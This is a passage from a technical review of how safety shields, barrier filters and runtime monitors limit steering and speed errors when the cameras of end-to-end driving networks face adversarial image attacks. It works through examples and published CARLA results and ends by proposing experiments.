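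The shield must also replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Suppose the safe steering interval runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the correct command is 0.28, and the attack raises it to 0.32. Clamping the command to 0.30 reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.02. A shield that straightened the wheels after every violation would increase the error to 0.28.

### A worked example

For example, suppose the correct steering value is 0.05, the policy outputs exactly that on the clean image, and the safe interval runs from −0.30 to 0.30. A steering attack then pushes the output to the right by the average deviation that Wu and colleagues measured at each perturbation size ε (on the 0–255 scale).

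| ε | Output under attack | Output after the shield | Error before the shield | Error after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.300 | 0.478 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1.540 | 0.300 | 1.490 | 0.250 |

At ε = 0.1, the output is nearly four times the correct value, but it is within the safe interval, so the shield leaves it alone. At ε = 1, the shield cuts the error roughly in half. A further fourfold increase in ε makes no difference to the final error, because both outputs stop at the same boundary. (Without a shield, the steering would stop at full lock, so the real error at ε = 4 would be 0.95, not 1.49.)

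The shield therefore caps the error at the distance between the correct value and the boundary. This distance is 0.25 on the right and 0.35 on the left, so an attacker who wants the largest error would push the car left. An attacker can also avoid triggering the shield. Interpolating between Wu and colleagues' results suggests that the average deviation reaches 0.25 at an ε of about 0.4, so the shield would not correct a typical attack with a smaller ε.

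A shield with no other information can't remove the remaining error. An output of 0.195 could be an attacked version of 0.05 or the right steering for a gentle bend, and it passes the safety check in both cases. To correct the error, the shield would need a second estimate of the correct steering as well as a set of safe values.

The table describes a single frame with invented limits. If full lock is 25°, a value of 0.30 is 7.5°, and at 15 metres per second the car would cross the lane line in about 0.4 seconds if it held that angle. A barrier filter would tighten its limits as the car moved towards the line. With the constants used earlier (p₁ = p₂ = 2), suppose an attack keeps the policy's output above the right-hand limit in every frame. The filter then applies the limit itself, and the gap between the car and the line after t seconds is

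h(t) = 0.85(1 + 2t)e^(−2t)

The gap between the car and the lane line shrinks from 0.85 metres to 0.35 metres after one second and to 1.5 centimetres after three. In this model, the car never crosses the line, but it ends up driving alongside it, 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane. By then the filter's steering command is almost zero, which would be correct for a centred car, but this car should be steering back to the middle.

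### When the safe set is wrong

The proof also assumes that the safe set contains the correct command. Suppose the attacked image changes the shield's estimate of the car's position and moves the safe interval from [−0.30, 0.30] to [0.40, 0.90]. The correct steering is still 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the policy's output of 0.195 is below the new lower limit, so the shield raises it to 0.40, and the error grows from 0.145 to 0.35. The original output was wrong but safe, and the shield has replaced it with one outside the true safe interval. At ε = 1, the output of 0.528 is inside the false interval and passes unchanged, with an error of 0.478.

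An estimation error could cause such a shift through the lane-keeping limits. For a centred car driving straight, the true limits are 2.3° of steering to either side. If the image makes the car appear 1.5 metres too far left, the filter requires between 1.8° and 6.5° of steering to the right, which steers the centred car out of its lane. The filter would override even a perfect command from the policy.

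Clamping to a false interval can increase the error by at most the distance from the correct value to that interval. This is because a clamp never moves two values further apart, so the attacked output and the correct value are at least as close after both are clamped as they were before. At ε = 0.1, the original error is 0.145 and the distance is 0.35, so the final error is at most 0.495. Projection onto any convex set has the same property. Small mistakes in the safe set can therefore add only small errors, though an attacker who can move the interval a long way can still add large ones.

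A safe set can also exclude the correct command when there is no attack. If a bend needs a steering value of 0.35 and the upper limit is 0.30, the shield introduces an error of 0.05 in every frame, always in the same direction. Narrowing the interval to between −0.10 and 0.10 would reduce the largest rightward error in the worked example from 0.25 to 0.05, but on the bend it would raise the error without an attack from 0.05 to 0.25. A rule against leaving the lane can cause a similar error when a parked car blocks the way, since the correct command may be to cross the line. One version of the system that Xiao and colleagues describe allows for this with discs that keep the car on the road when it is empty but move to cover any obstacles, so that the car can leave its lane to get past.

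### Where the limits come from

Xiao and colleagues' tests of the camera-based BarrierNet show how much a shield depends on accurate information. In simulated obstacle avoidance on unattacked images, the crash rate was 0.53 without the barriers, 0.28 with barriers based on the network's own estimates, and 0.03 with barriers given the obstacle's true position. Most of the crashes that remained when the barriers used the network's estimates were therefore due to errors in those estimates. Crashes rose especially sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position, which can put the obstacle on the wrong side of the car.

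A shield built as a separate module can still rely on the same information as the policy. In the ShieldNN tests, the policy and the filter used the same measurements of distance and angle. SafetyNet's planner and fallback layer depend on the same perception system, so a road user that it misses could be absent from both the planner's inputs and the collision check.

Whether a shield can limit the error from an attacked image thus depends on where it gets its information. If its limits come from sensors that the attack doesn't affect, the safe set stays correct and the nearest safe command can't increase the error. If the limits come from the attacked image, as in the camera-based BarrierNet, the attacker can influence both the command and the limits, so the proof no longer applies.

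## What happens when shielded systems are attacked?

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would measure one driving regressor's steering error under FGSM attack at several values of ε, with the shield on and off. Wu and colleagues varied ε but had no shield, and Ferlez and colleagues switched ShieldNN on and off without an attacker.

In the closest substitute for a direct test, researchers put the same adversarial pattern in front of a car with its override rules on and then off. Another study applied bounded image attacks to two driving systems, only one of which has a safety controller. The remaining evidence is weaker because it comes from tests with random noise, tests of a guard on unattacked images, and attacks on planners without a guard.

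### Override rules and adversarial patches

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. Each agent is a complete program, including the learned model and the code that turns the model's output into commands. The attacker knows the model's weights and places a printed patch on the road, but can't alter the GPS signal or the agent's code. Unlike in a gradient-sign attack, the attacker can change the pixels in the patch by any amount, but the patch covers only part of the image and its printed pattern stays the same as the car approaches.

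Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, predict waypoints, which are points the car should pass through. The direction towards these points is the aim angle. A PID controller, a standard feedback controller, turns the aim angle into a steering command using the present error, its running total and its rate of change. Both agents also have a GPS rule that makes them ignore the waypoints and steer towards the next GPS target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it. The third agent, Rails, outputs steering, throttle and brake directly and doesn't use GPS targets.

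The GPS rule checks whether the command agrees with the route, not whether it is safe, so it isn't a safety shield in the strict sense. When it intervenes, it substitutes a second estimate of the correct direction instead of just moving the command to the nearest permitted value. A shield would need such an estimate to restore accuracy.

Wong and colleagues designed one patch to send the car left into the oncoming lane on a straight road, another to make it miss a right turn, and a third to make it stop.

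| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch, GPS rule on | Steering patch, GPS rule off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Attack failed | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Rails | Car stopped | – | – |

The steering results cover only TCP and NEAT. In both agents, the patch changed the aim angle, but the steering command stayed close to what it was without the patch. The researchers also tested TCP with its override rules switched off, keeping the model, patch and location the same. The car left its lane, so the rules must have prevented this in the earlier test.

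NEAT resisted the patch even without its rules, which Wong and colleagues tentatively attribute to its PID controller. Another of their tests suggests the controller offers limited protection. They replaced the aim angle with a constant left turn, as if an attacker had complete control of the model's output. Neither agent left its lane with the rules on, but when the rules were off, the PID controller passed the turn on to the wheels and the car left its lane. NEAT's controller can therefore carry out a wrong turn if the aim angle is wrong enough for long enough. The patch only weakened the right turn NEAT was already planning, which may have been too small a change.

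The TCP test is the best evidence that a layer after the model can bring an attacked steering command back to roughly the correct value. But it shows this only with plotted steering curves from two locations and doesn't measure the error. The correction also depends on a GPS signal that the attacker couldn't tamper with. The test reports no collision rates, so its only evidence about crashes is that the car stayed out of the wrong lane.

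The GPS rule lets through errors below a threshold. Wong and colleagues optimised their patches against the model alone, without trying to keep the waypoints just inside that threshold. Using the competition routes, they calculated that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule alone may not be enough in the rest. They also cite earlier research in which GPS rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

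None of the agents' rules prevented the stopping attack. TCP stopped in all three trials, but not when the patch was random noise or had been optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting. A rule that compares directions isn't triggered when the planned path shrinks to nothing, and a stationary car passes most safety checks. The car didn't crash, but its output was badly wrong and it made no further progress.

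### Two agents, one safety controller

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) alter images in a way that is closer to a gradient-sign attack. They changed only the camera images of two agents in CARLA, TransFuser and InterFuser, which also use LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance.

InterFuser's network predicts waypoints, a map of nearby objects and the state of traffic rules such as red lights. A safety controller, which TransFuser lacks, uses these predictions to set the steering, throttle and brake. The controller therefore relies on the attacked network for information about the road, although the unattacked LiDAR also contributes to that information.

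The bounded attack, called Steal Now, Attack Later (SNAL), adds faint traces of objects that aren't there. It is a black-box attack in which the attacker can't query the driving agent. Sahu and colleagues tested ε values of 4 and 8, evidently on the 0–255 scale. At 20 frames per second, they attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh.

The performance measure is CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65 and running a red light by 0.7. All the results come from one 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic.

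| ε | Frames attacked | TransFuser score | TransFuser collisions | InterFuser score | InterFuser collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100.0 | 0 | 74.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Every frame | 23.4 | 3 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Every 4th | 1.1 | 7 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Every 11th | 60.0 | 1 | 42.0 | 1 |
| 8 | Every frame | 5.4 | 5 | 50.0 | 1 |
| 8 | Every 4th | 21.6 | 3 | 35.0 | 1 |
| 8 | Every 11th | 60.0 | 1 | 42.0 | 1 |

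Averaged over the six attacks, TransFuser's score fell by 71%, from 100 to 28.6, and InterFuser's fell by 31%, from 74.2 to 51.5. Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety controller. TransFuser had 20 collisions over the six attacked runs, and InterFuser had four.

InterFuser's penalties imply that some of its collisions were with pedestrians, which are penalized more heavily than collisions with vehicles or fixed objects. Its score of 50 with a single collision is possible only if it hit a pedestrian, and its score of 35 only if it hit a pedestrian and ran a red light. TransFuser's penalties are consistent with hitting only vehicles and fixed objects. InterFuser ran a red light in five of its six attacked runs, and TransFuser in one.

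This comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety controller, because the two agents also have different networks that predict different things. InterFuser's network may be less sensitive to this attack, or its slower driving may give it more time to avoid a collision. To separate these explanations, someone would have to attack InterFuser with its controller on and off.

The results also seem to vary widely between runs. Without an attack, InterFuser drove so slowly, with so many unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74.24% of the route. Under all six SNAL attacks it completed the whole route. The attack may have suppressed some of the unnecessary stops, or the unattacked run may have been unusually slow, but one result per setting is not enough to tell. TransFuser's scores are just as erratic. At an ε of 4, it did far worse when the attacker altered every fourth frame than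 when the attacker altered every frame.

None of these results measures steering error. The closest measure is the car's average distance from the lane centre, which for InterFuser was 0.14 metres without an attack and 0.10 to 0.19 metres under SNAL. For TransFuser, it was 0.23 metres without an attack and 0.14 to 0.38 metres with one. The attack therefore had little effect on lane keeping, and most of the collisions probably came from failing to slow down. These results are thus little evidence of whether the controller could correct a steering attack.

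A stronger disturbance did push InterFuser out of its lane. Sahu and colleagues simulated Poltergeist, an attack that blurs the picture by disturbing the camera's image stabiliser with sound waves. With every frame blurred, InterFuser completed 9% of the route, had two collisions and drove an average of 5.1 metres from the lane centre. TransFuser completed 65% and had 11 collisions. The blur is much easier to see than a gradient-sign perturbation, but the result shows that a safety controller can fail to keep a car on the road when its camera images are badly degraded.

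The paper's own defence is a detector, a small network that checks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, but it had been trained on the same three types of attack, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Sahu and colleagues suggest that after a detection a car could switch to a backup controller and, for example, park safely, but they leave this to future work. Such a switch might prevent a crash, but it would end the journey without recovering the correct steering.

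### Barrier layers and random noise

*ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) tested barrier layers on noisy camera images. ABNet combines several BarrierNets, the trainable barrier layers described in the previous section, and outputs a weighted average of their commands. Each barrier condition is linear in the command, so an average of commands that satisfy such conditions also satisfies a condition of this kind. Averaging therefore preserves the safety guarantee, provided that the car's estimated state is correct.

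The driving test has a parked car in the road. Each model made 100 simulated runs on clean images and 100 on images with random noise of 50% of the image values. The fixed barrier is an earlier design whose settings don't change with the image.

| Model | Crashed, clean | Crashed, noisy | Passed the obstacle, clean | Passed the obstacle, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 6% | 31% | 94% | 69% |
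| Fixed barrier | 4% | 1% | 39% | 37% |
| Single BarrierNet | 3% | 23% | 33% | 37% |
| ABNet, 10 BarrierNets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Noise made the single BarrierNet crash nearly as often as the network without a barrier, while the fixed barrier remained effective. A likely reason is that BarrierNet calculates its barrier settings from the image, so noise can loosen the limits that should contain its effect. Xiao and colleagues attribute the crashes to badly learned settings, which matter more because the software enforces the barrier condition only at discrete time steps and the car can cross the limit between them.

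With the fixed barrier, the car rarely crashed but often failed to pass the obstacle. On noisy images, it crashed in 1% of runs, passed the obstacle in 37%, and did neither in the other 62%. ABNet avoided this trade-off because it had learned to steer around the obstacle instead of braking in front of it.

ABNet's perfect record on noisy images doesn't carry over to gradient-sign attacks. Averaging the separate commands works well against noise because their random errors partly cancel. But a white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of the average and choose a perturbation that pushes the combined command in one direction.

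The noise is also weaker than it looks. ABNet's camera image has 20,925 values. Suppose the noise moved each value up or down at random by 128 brightness levels, half the full range. In a linear model with equal gradients, the average size of its effect would match that of a gradient-sign attack with an ε of only about 0.7. The matching ε would be larger with uneven gradients, but a network can tolerate very heavy noise and still be vulnerable to a faint attack.

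The only accuracy figure reported for the driving test is how much the commands varied between runs. This doesn't measure whether the commands were correct, because a controller that always steered half a degree too far right would have no variation.

Two simpler tests in the same paper do report both safety and command error, with 10% noise added to a handful of input numbers instead of an image. In the first, a small robot drives around an obstacle. The network without a barrier had a mean squared error of 0.007 and hit the obstacle in at least one of 100 runs, while the single BarrierNet had an error of 0.014 and never hit it. In the second, a robot arm moves an object past an obstacle. The barrier again prevented every collision, but the error was lower with the barrier (0.00023) than without it (0.00036).

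The barrier improved safety in both tests, but command error rose in one and fell in the other. The errors vary enough between runs that neither difference is certain. The comparison also favours the barrier, because the "correct" commands came from a controller that used barriers. Even so, these tests show that a system can prevent collisions without reducing command error. In the small-robot test, an average of several networks without barriers had the lowest error (0.004) but still hit the obstacle.

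### A guard on unattacked images

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) come closest to the right comparison in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, but they did not test an attack. They added a safety guard to TransFuser v6, a recent version of the agent that Sahu and colleagues attacked, without changing the network's weights.

The guard has five rules. Four limit the throttle or require braking for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits steering. The guard then finds the command closest to the policy's own that obeys every rule. Since each rule limits only one of the two command values, this amounts to clamping the throttle-and-brake value and the steering value separately. The previous section showed that such a guard can't increase the error if the limits are right.

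The red-light rule illustrates how a limit depends on perception. It calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop,

v_stop = √(2ad)

where a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the stop line. It then limits the throttle-and-brake value u, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), to

u ≤ (v_stop − v) / v_comfort

where v is the current speed and v_comfort is a constant that sets how strongly the car reacts. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from the line, with a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared and a v_comfort of 5 metres per second. Then v_stop is 12.6 metres per second and u can be at most −0.47, which is nearly half braking. If an attacked image made the line seem 40 metres away, v_stop would be 17.9 metres per second and the limit would rise to 0.58, so the guard would let the car accelerate towards the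 red light.

The guard takes detected objects, a map of the surroundings and the planned waypoints from the same pass through the policy network that produces the command, so an attacked image could corrupt both the command and several of the guard's limits. The red-light rule is especially exposed because it also becomes weaker when the network is less confident that it sees a red light.

The guard's obstacle rule uses radar to find solid objects even when the network doesn't recognise them, and an attacker who changes only camera pixels can't alter the radar signal. In one test scene, the policy mistook a painted wall for open road and drove towards it, and the guard stopped the car. This was the closest thing to an image attack in the study, although the painting wasn't made using the network's gradients.

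The guard has a more basic limitation against steering attacks because it has no rule that keeps the car in its lane. Its only steering rule prevents turns so sharp that the car would lose grip. As calculated in the previous section, a car can leave its lane in under a second even with a limit on sideways acceleration. The obstacle rule might brake if the new path led towards something solid, but it checks only a corridor around the planned waypoints. The guard narrows this corridor if the waypoints swing steadily to one side, which it treats as a sign that the policy is avoiding an obstacle, but a steering attack could produce the same kind of swing.

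The guard was tested on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has familiar objects and layouts, and the other has the same hazard with an unfamiliar appearance or layout.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success rate, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
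| Driving score, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The success rate counts only routes completed without a serious failure. On unfamiliar scenes it rose by 10.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, which accounts for the paper's reported reduction of "up to 53%". Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and those with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%.

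The guard reduced crashes by slowing the car. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score barely changed because it penalises lost progress as well as collisions. When the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and the route timed out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can block a dangerous command but can't find a safe path if the policy doesn't propose one.

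The researchers didn't measure how close the shielded commands were to the correct ones. Their comparison is also imperfect, because they ran only the shielded system themselves and took the unshielded results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Differences between simulator runs may explain part of the smaller changes, though probably not the halving of pedestrian collisions.

### A proposed filter for planners that rank paths

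The four planners in *Off the Rails* have no separate safety check after scoring their candidate paths. The paper recommends a safety filter between the scoring step and the car, and its theoretical appendix specifies that the filter should not be learned. The main experiments don't include such a filter, so their collision rates show only how often the planners crash without one.

Two of the planners, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, learn to do something similar. They predict whether each candidate path would cause a collision or leave the road, and include these predictions in the path's score. GTRS-DP scores paths only by how closely they resemble human driving. Under the DERAIL attack at an ε of 8/255, GTRS-DP left the road in 60.4% of scenes, GTRS-Aug in 47.9% and GTRS-Dense in 10.5%.

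The learned safety scores may help, but they can't explain the whole pattern. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense use the same kinds of safety score, yet the gap between them is three times the gap between GTRS-Aug and GTRS-DP. The scores also come from the attacked image, so the attacker can make a dangerous path look safe. GTRS-Dense, which had the fewest collisions of the four under attack, still braked or accelerated uncomfortably hard in 43% of scenes.

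A filter that used the true positions of other road users could reject dangerous paths, but this wouldn't necessarily restore the original choice. Suppose that on a clean image the planner scores keeping its speed at 0.90, braking hard at 0.80 and swerving into an occupied lane at 0.70. An attack changes these scores to 0.78, 0.82 and 0.88. Without a filter, the car swerves. With one, it brakes hard, because that path has the highest remaining score. The car avoids the collision, but the planner still ranks braking hard above keeping its speed, which was the correct choice.

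### The experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment could use existing methods. It needs a steering regressor with fixed weights, such as a version of PilotNet, and a barrier filter that keeps the car in its lane. The attacks should target the steering output directly, increasing it in some runs and decreasing it in others. The experiment could run both FGSM and PGD at ε values of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control, and tests on unattacked images would measure how much the shield degrades normal driving.

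The first stage would use recorded images from a simulator so that every condition has the same frames. For each frame, the researchers would record the steering before and after the shield and compare both with the human's steering and with the clean output. They should also report how often the shield intervened, because an average improvement could come from large corrections on a few frames while most of the wrong commands passed unchanged.

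In the second stage, the attacked policy would drive the car. The car would soon reach different positions than in an unattacked run, so the steering from that run would no longer be a suitable reference. A better reference is a controller that calculates the correct steering from the car's exact position in the simulator.

An experiment should compare three versions of the shield: one that receives the car's exact position, one that uses a sensor the attacker can't alter, and one that estimates the position from the attacked camera image. If the first works and the last fails, the problem is the shield's position estimate rather than its rules.

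The answer would come from plotting the steering error against ε, with and without the shield:

| Error with the shield as ε grows | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Stays close to the error on clean images | The shield restores accuracy |
| Rises, then levels off below the error without the shield | The shield limits the error but doesn't remove it |
| Matches the error without the shield | The shield doesn't intervene, or its limits are too loose |
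| Exceeds the error without the shield | The shield's limits are wrong, or it makes poor substitutions |

A barrier filter with accurate information should lead to the second result, for the reasons given in the previous section. The fourth result becomes possible when the filter relies on the attacked camera.

Shields should also be tested against an attacker who knows their limits and keeps the steering just inside them. Such an attacker never triggers a correction but can't cause the largest errors. This is the hardest case for any shield that only checks whether a command is allowed, and none of the studies above includes it.

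Closed-loop tests need many more runs than most of these studies used. If a shield cut lane departures from 40% of runs to 20%, ten runs without it and ten with it would produce about four departures and two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 200 runs each, the expected numbers would be 80 and 40, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Studies should record collisions, lane departures, steering error and distance covered for every run, because a shield that always stopped the car would prevent most collisions but be useless for driving.

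## Can a shield allow for a deceived camera?

Barrier filters usually treat the car's estimated position as exact, so an attacked image that shifts the estimate also shifts the filter's limits. A more cautious filter allows for some error in the estimate and looks for a command that is safe for every position within that range. If the range contains the true position, the filter can keep the car safe even when the camera is deceived. But a wider range leaves fewer commands, and the correct one may not be among them. The filter is designed to guarantee safety, not to recover the command the policy would have given on a clean image.

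### Checking every position the image could hide

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a filter of this kind for vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their position from sensor readings. The designer assumes that the attack changes each pixel by at most ε. The filter receives only the attacked image, but if the assumption holds, the clean image is within ε of it at every pixel.

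The filter then needs the lowest and highest position estimates that the network could give for any of those possible clean images. There are far too many images to try one by one. A verification program called CROWN instead encloses the network between two linear functions of the pixels, one that never exceeds the network's output and one that never falls below it. If the lower function has weights w and constant b, its smallest value over all the possible images is

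w·x′ + b − ε‖w‖₁

where x′ is the attacked image. The last term has the same form as the first-order estimate of a gradient-sign attack, ε‖g‖₁. That estimate describes one perturbation and can be too small, whereas CROWN's bound covers every perturbation within ε and can only be too large. The filter widens the resulting range by the network's ordinary error on clean images, which the designer must measure beforehand.

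The remaining part is a table of values that the designer computes in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. This method treats driving as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the vehicle safe, and disturbances such as wind, which can push it out of the safe region. Each vehicle state gets a value V, which is zero or more if the controller can keep the vehicle safe whatever the disturbances are, and negative if disturbances can force the vehicle out of the safe region despite the controller.

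While the vehicle is moving, the filter scores each command u by its worst outcome:

Φ(u) = the lowest V of the next state, over every position in the range and every disturbance

If the policy's command scores zero or more, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the highest-scoring command. That command is often the most forceful one available, not the nearest safe one, so the earlier proof that a shield can't increase the error doesn't apply.

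Rober and colleagues tested the filter in three simulations, using PGD attacks in the first two and a constant sensor error of size ε in the third.

| System | Attacked input | ε | Comparison | GUARDIAN | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | Camera image of 8 × 16 pixels | 0.021 | No filter: left the runway | Stayed on the runway | 0.032 s |
| Vehicle in a 10-metre square | Distances to four landmarks | 0.05 | Ordinary reachability filter: some runs unsafe | All runs safe | 0.0042 s |
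| One-dimensional system | One sensor reading | 0.1 and 0.2 | Three robust barrier filters: over-cautious, unsafe or unable to find a command | Safe | Not given |

The aircraft test is the closest to driving. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The paper gives no pixel scale, but if pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.021 is about 5 brightness levels out of 255. For about three metres of the taxi run, the range of possible positions extended beyond the safe region, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 other paths consistent with the attacked images, and all stayed on the runway.

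The guarantee held there because turning right made every position in the range safer. The proof requires that, whenever the filter intervenes, turning in one direction makes every position in the range safer, or the equivalent for another command. It covers only systems with one command value, such as steering. If the range is so wide that the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, neither turn makes every position safer. In the one-dimensional test, where the safe region runs from −1 to 1, the guarantee no longer holds once the range extends below −0.99 and above 0.99.

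These systems are far smaller than a driving network. The aircraft's image has 128 values, compared with 153,600 for the network that Wu and colleagues attacked. CROWN's computing time grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons, but the table of values grows exponentially with the number of variables in the vehicle's state. At 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million entries and six require a trillion. A steering regressor such as PilotNet also has no position estimate for GUARDIAN to bound, so GUARDIAN would need a second network to estimate the car's position from the image.

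### The price of assuming a larger ε

For example, the assumed ε makes the shield more cautious when a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The car can stop in time from any speed up to √(2ad), where a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the obstacle, as in the red-light rule from the previous section.

Suppose that a is 6 metres per second squared, the camera network estimates the distance at 40 metres, and each brightness level of ε allows an attack to move the estimate by up to 5 metres either way. The filter must plan for the shortest distance in the range. Ignoring reaction time, the limits are:

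| Assumed ε (0–255 scale) | Possible distances | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | 21.9 m/s |
| 2 | 30–50 m | 19.0 m/s |
| 4 | 20–60 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 6 | 10–70 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 8 | 0–80 m | 0 m/s |

A car travelling at 15 metres per second could keep its speed at an ε of 4, but would have to slow to 11 at an ε of 6. At an ε of 8, the obstacle could be touching the bumper, so stopping is the only command safe for every distance in the range. The filter imposes these limits on clean images too, because it can't detect attacks.

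The filter's caution can prevent a collision, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to strand the car. Suppose the designer assumes an ε of 4 and the obstacle really is 40 metres away. If the attacker raises the estimate to 60 metres, the range becomes 40–80 metres and the speed limit is still safe. If the attacker lowers it to 20 metres, the range becomes 0–40 metres and the car must stop well short of the obstacle.

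The guarantee no longer holds if the designer assumes too small an ε. If the designer assumes an ε of 2 and the attacker uses 4, an estimate of 60 metres gives a range of 50–70 metres and a speed limit of 24.5 metres per second. A car at that speed would still be travelling at 11 metres per second when it hit the obstacle.

Real networks can have wide ranges of error. Chen and colleagues caused an average error of 18.3 metres in Supercombo at close range. A filter that allowed for that error would have to treat any estimate below 18.3 metres as a possible collision.

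Steering limits tighten in the same way. The lane-keeping filter described earlier lets a centred car at 15 metres per second steer up to 2.3° to either side. If the car could be half a metre further left or right than it appears, the limit falls to 1.0° either way. If the error could be 0.85 metres, the car may only drive straight ahead, and beyond that no steering angle satisfies both the left and right limits.

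An attack can still make the filter override a correct command. Suppose the filter allows for an error of half a metre, and an attack makes a centred car appear half a metre too far right. The filter must then allow for any position from the centre to one metre right of it, so it requires between 0.4° and 2.3° of left steering, although the correct angle is zero. If the attack continues and the policy otherwise steers correctly, the car settles about 15 centimetres left of centre, which is safe but slightly wrong.

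### A certified range for road grip

CROWN has to analyse every layer of a network. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, instead obtain a range by running the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and taking the median output. If the attack's L2 norm is at most ε and the noise has a standard deviation of v, the median for the clean image must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the attacked one:

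lower percentile = Φ(−ε/v)  upper percentile = Φ(ε/v)

Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution, not GUARDIAN's score. The range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile when ε equals v, and from about the 2nd to the 98th when ε is twice v. The method works with any network because it uses only the network's outputs, but it requires running the network many times per image.

In one driving system, the camera network uses the weather or the road surface to estimate how well the tyres grip. A controller takes the range of possible grip and chooses the highest speed at which the steering stays stable across that whole range. Without this precaution, an attack that makes a snowy road look sunny would lead the car to drive too fast.

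On images from CARLA, a PGD attack raised the instability score of the unprotected system from 0 to 200. With the certified range, the score stayed at 0. The chosen speed was 16.82 (the paper gives no unit) without an attack or protection, and between 16.65 and 16.79 with protection, which is at most 1% lower. The results on two sets of real road images were similar.

The loss may be so small because the attack was weak for a gradient-sign attack. Yang and colleagues give its strength as 255. If that is an L2 norm on the 0–255 scale, it is smaller than 392, the norm of a gradient-sign attack with an ε of 1 on Wu and colleagues' image. Yang and colleagues note that assuming a larger perturbation widens the range and degrades performance, to the point where the vehicle stops.

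A second version of their system classifies the weather and certifies only that an attack can't replace the label with a less cautious one. In light rain, "snow" counts as a safe label and "sunny" doesn't. On a sunny road, every label is safe. A certified label can therefore be wrong, and the car drives needlessly slowly if it mistakes a sunny day for snow. This version was also less effective. At its best noise setting, it cut the instability score on attacked CARLA images from 200 to 6.36 rather than to 0.

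Neither version addresses a steering attack, because the camera supplies only the estimate of grip. The controller treats the car's position in the lane as known.

### Relying on other sensors

GUARDIAN and certified control limit how much an attacker can change the image. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) instead limits which sensors the attacker can reach. It allows the attacker to falsify those sensors' readings by any amount and assumes the other sensors have only ordinary noise.

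The designer lists the groups of sensors that an attacker might control. For each group, a separate Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from noisy readings, uses only the sensors outside that group. At least one estimate is therefore free of false readings, whichever group the attacker controls. The controller looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all the estimates.

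A false reading can pull the estimates so far apart that no such command exists. The software then makes further estimates, each ignoring two groups of sensors, and drops any original estimate that differs too much from them. This works only if the sensors left after removing any two groups still provide enough information to track the vehicle.

In a CARLA simulation, a small robot had to pass a pedestrian without leaving the road. It had two satellite-positioning receivers and an inertial sensor, and the attacker falsified a reading from one receiver. The robot stayed safe when it used the fault-tolerant barrier but hit the pedestrian when it used an ordinary learned barrier. The test involved no camera and compared a single path for each method.

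A designer could put the camera on the list of suspect sensors, but the car would then need another way to find its lane, such as satellite positioning with a detailed map. Such a car could calculate the correct steering as well as the safe limits. The controller that Zhang and colleagues tested instead chooses the smallest command that satisfies the barrier conditions, whatever the correct command would be.

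### Sounding an alarm and falling back

A monitor checks for signs that the camera network has failed and hands control to a fallback, such as braking to a halt. The fallback must still be possible when the monitor detects a failure. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that ensures this by making two plans at every step. One plan uses the camera, while the other uses only measurements that don't depend on it and must end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe without the camera. Both plans begin with the same command, so carrying out that command never rules out the fallback.

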